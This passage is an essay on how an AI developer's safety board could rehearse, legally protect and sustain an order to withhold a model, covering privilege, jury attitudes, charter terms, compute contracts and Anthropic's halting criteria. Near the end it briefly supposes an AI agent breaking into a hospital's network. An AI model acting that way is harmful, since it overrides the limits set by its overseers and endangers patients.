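Withholding a model is mainly a business decision, so legal privilege may not cover the exercise, and directors should write every page as if an opponent will read it. They can still protect a narrower piece of work done for legal advice. After Target's data breach, one team of consultants investigated for the card companies and another informed Target's lawyers, and the court protected the second team's work. A safety board could likewise ask its lawyer for a separate memo on whether the cloud contract allows a demand for early payment. The board generally can't withhold a report as privileged and also cite it in court as proof of its care.

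### Does a record of foreseen harm help or hurt?

Whether records of an exercise help or hurt directors in court depends on who judges the case. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most shareholder suits against directors of Delaware companies, has no juries. Its judges start from the business judgment rule, which the law-firm memo *Significant Delaware Corporation Law Amendments Enacted* sets out. They assume that directors informed themselves and sincerely tried to serve the company, unless a shareholder shows otherwise. Records of a careful exercise support that presumption, and a lack of records can weaken the directors' defense. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, partly because the company's minutes showed no regular board discussion of food safety.

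People injured by a model could sue in other courts, before a jury. For *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car accident. They were more likely to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, if the company had weighed the risks against the costs. They also set larger penalties when the company's analysis placed a higher value on human life. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun was not surprised, given the public outrage when people learned that Ford had compared costs and benefits and rejected an $11 safety change to each Pinto. Viscusi argues that liability should depend on the company's decision, because punishing the analysis discourages companies from thinking about safety.

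A premortem on releasing a model is the most dangerous document a safety board can have if it then releases the model. A lawyer for the victims could read the directors' own description of the harm aloud in court. A board that imagined the same harm and withheld the model would be in a much better position. Directors should therefore record, next to each foreseen harm, what they did about it and why they accepted any remaining risk. Some jurors would punish them anyway, since the companies in Viscusi's cases also had reasons. But directors who never ask what could go wrong lose their best chance to prevent both the injury and the lawsuit.

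### Losing the nerve to act

A board could easily drop a sound order after hearing in an exercise how the investor, the staff and the cloud partner would fight it. The exercise specifies who would act and when, while the harm from a release may be a vague possibility. Premortems also lower people's confidence in a plan, which makes this mistake more likely.

Suppose the board is right to order the company to withhold the model. If the order holds, it prevents harm worth 100 units. If opponents force a reversal, the company releases the model anyway and the board loses standing worth 50 units. With a 40% chance of reversal, the expected value of acting without a rehearsal is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. If a rehearsal cuts that chance to 25%, the expected value rises to 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 50 = 62.5.

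Let *d* be the chance that the rehearsal scares the board out of acting. The rehearsal is then worth (1 − *d*) × 62.5, which falls below 40 once *d* passes 36%. If the rehearsal cuts the chance of reversal only to 35%, it stops being worthwhile once *d* passes about 16%. The case for rehearsing therefore depends on keeping *d* small. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much a rehearsal reduces reversals or how often it frightens a board.

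One way to do that is to agree beforehand to base the decision on whether to withhold the model on the test results, and to use the exercise only to adjust the date, wording and preparations. The rule needs an exception for an order that would almost certainly fail. As Stokel-Walker notes, most of the directors who removed Sam Altman were leaving OpenAI's board as he returned, so they could not restrain the company again. A board facing similar odds might issue a narrower order, such as a ban on outside release, so that its members keep their seats and can act on a more dangerous model later.

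A chair who has already decided to release the model can misuse the same exercise. Even if the board fixes the number of runs in advance, the chair can still quote only the frightening parts.

Rehearsing also takes time. Two briefs, eight groups and a revised order could easily take three weeks. If staff use the model inside the company during that time, the danger from internal use continues.

### Knowing what will happen and being unable to stop it

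Foreseeing that researchers might resign helps a board only if it uses the warning to prepare. The researchers can still leave, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

The power a board needs depends on the decision. Dismissing a chief executive fails if nobody will work for the replacement. An order not to release a model can hold despite many resignations, as long as the directors keep their seats and enough people stay to guard the model. However, those who leave may build something similar for a rival.

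Charter terms decide whether the directors keep their seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, creates a class of stock that lets employees vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If he is right, staff players in a game about Anthropic need to be able to vote as well as resign. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the Trust's own agreement, which is not public. Trustees preparing for a dispute should read that agreement before they rely on their majority.

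**Funding** determines how long the company can wait. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls in the 12 months after September 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). With no revenue and no other bills, the cash would cover those obligations for about 22 months at that rate. An investor's threat to delay an instalment should therefore frighten Anthropic's board less than it frightened the invented board. Losing customers is a bigger worry in a long delay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time while the computing bills continue.

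A financial stake can also make overseers less willing to act. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company it oversees, so halting a release could reduce the value of its assets. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

**Computing contracts** tend to protect the supplier. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). But a safety board needs the supplier to promise that it will keep delivering on the usual payment terms during a safety halt. The time to ask for this is when the developer signs or renews a large order.

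**Published criteria for halting** shift the argument from the board's motives to a measurement. In the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The July 2026 version says Anthropic cannot commit to its industry-wide safety recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and it falls short of them. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its reason is that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace. Under these terms, a chief executive opposing a halt could argue that neither condition applies, and the board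 would have to win that argument during the dispute.

**Shared reasons** are easier to arrange. The same policy requires Anthropic to give its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions to all staff with regular clearance. If a board halted a model because of risks described in those reports, many researchers would already have seen the evidence, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023.

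An exercise can show which arrangement is missing, especially if the organisers ask the people playing the board, as soon as they give in, what would have let them hold out.

| What happens in the game | What is probably missing | What the board could arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders replace directors during the halt | Charter terms | Removal only by a body with no stake in the release |
| The stand-in board gives in over a late instalment | Funding | Credit that the investor cannot cancel |
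| The cloud partner demands cash or cuts capacity | Computing contract | A clause that keeps normal terms during a safety halt |
| Players argue over whether the result justifies a halt | Criteria | A threshold and a named tester, agreed before testing |
| Staff back the chief executive because they have seen no evidence | Shared reasons | Regular access to test results |

Two or three more groups can then play the game with that arrangement in place. If the stand-in board still gives in, the organisers have probably misidentified the weakness or found only one of several.

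### When the other side learns about the exercise

Managers who discover that the board practises halting releases can make a halt more expensive. They might promise customers a launch date with penalties for delay, or accept a loan that falls due if the launch slips. AI executives are already rehearsing their response to politicians, so a board should expect them to prepare for the board too. The board can ask to see any contract that depends on a release date. Anthropic's policy requires an officer to check that major contracts are consistent with the policy, though the officer works for management.

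Adaptation can also help the board. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy promised to run exercises on incidents, including a pause in training, and to warn staff that pauses might happen. Staff who expect an occasional pause have less reason to treat one as a coup. The governance commitments in the July 2026 version keep the contract review but list no such exercises. A board can publish its halting criteria and its credit line, because opponents who know about them have less reason to attack. It can keep its list of feared counter-moves private.

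Repeated disputes change behaviour as well. If a board backs down after one open letter, the next letter will be easier to organise. If OpenAI's staff have come to expect short delays after two uncontested ones, they may react quite differently to a delay of 90 days. The organisers should date their findings and run the game again after a real halt, a new chief executive or a large new loan.

### When to skip the exercise

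If an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's network, the board or the staff on duty should shut it down, because nothing learned in three weeks of wargaming would justify the wait. A board should also skip the exercise if it can easily reverse the decision, as with a 48-hour hold on a release. In judging that, it has to count what would be lost even after a reversal. OpenAI reversed Altman's dismissal in four days, but the directors could not undo the damage to their own position. Nobody can recall a model once outsiders have downloaded it, so a board should rehearse a decision to release a model for download more than a decision to delay the release.

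An exercise also adds little when the main uncertainty is a fact that someone can look up. If the directors are worried about one clause in a loan agreement, they should read the agreement. If the law dictates both the action and its date, a game can give them practice but can't improve the decision. If surprise is essential, for example when the board is suspending an executive who might destroy evidence, the directors should plan with their lawyer and accept that they will fail to anticipate some counter-moves.

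In many urgent cases, the board can impose a two-week hold, tell the staff why and when it ends, and use that time to rehearse the 90-day order. The chief executive will see from the hold that a dispute is coming, so the directors should secure the credit line and read the cloud contract before they announce the hold.
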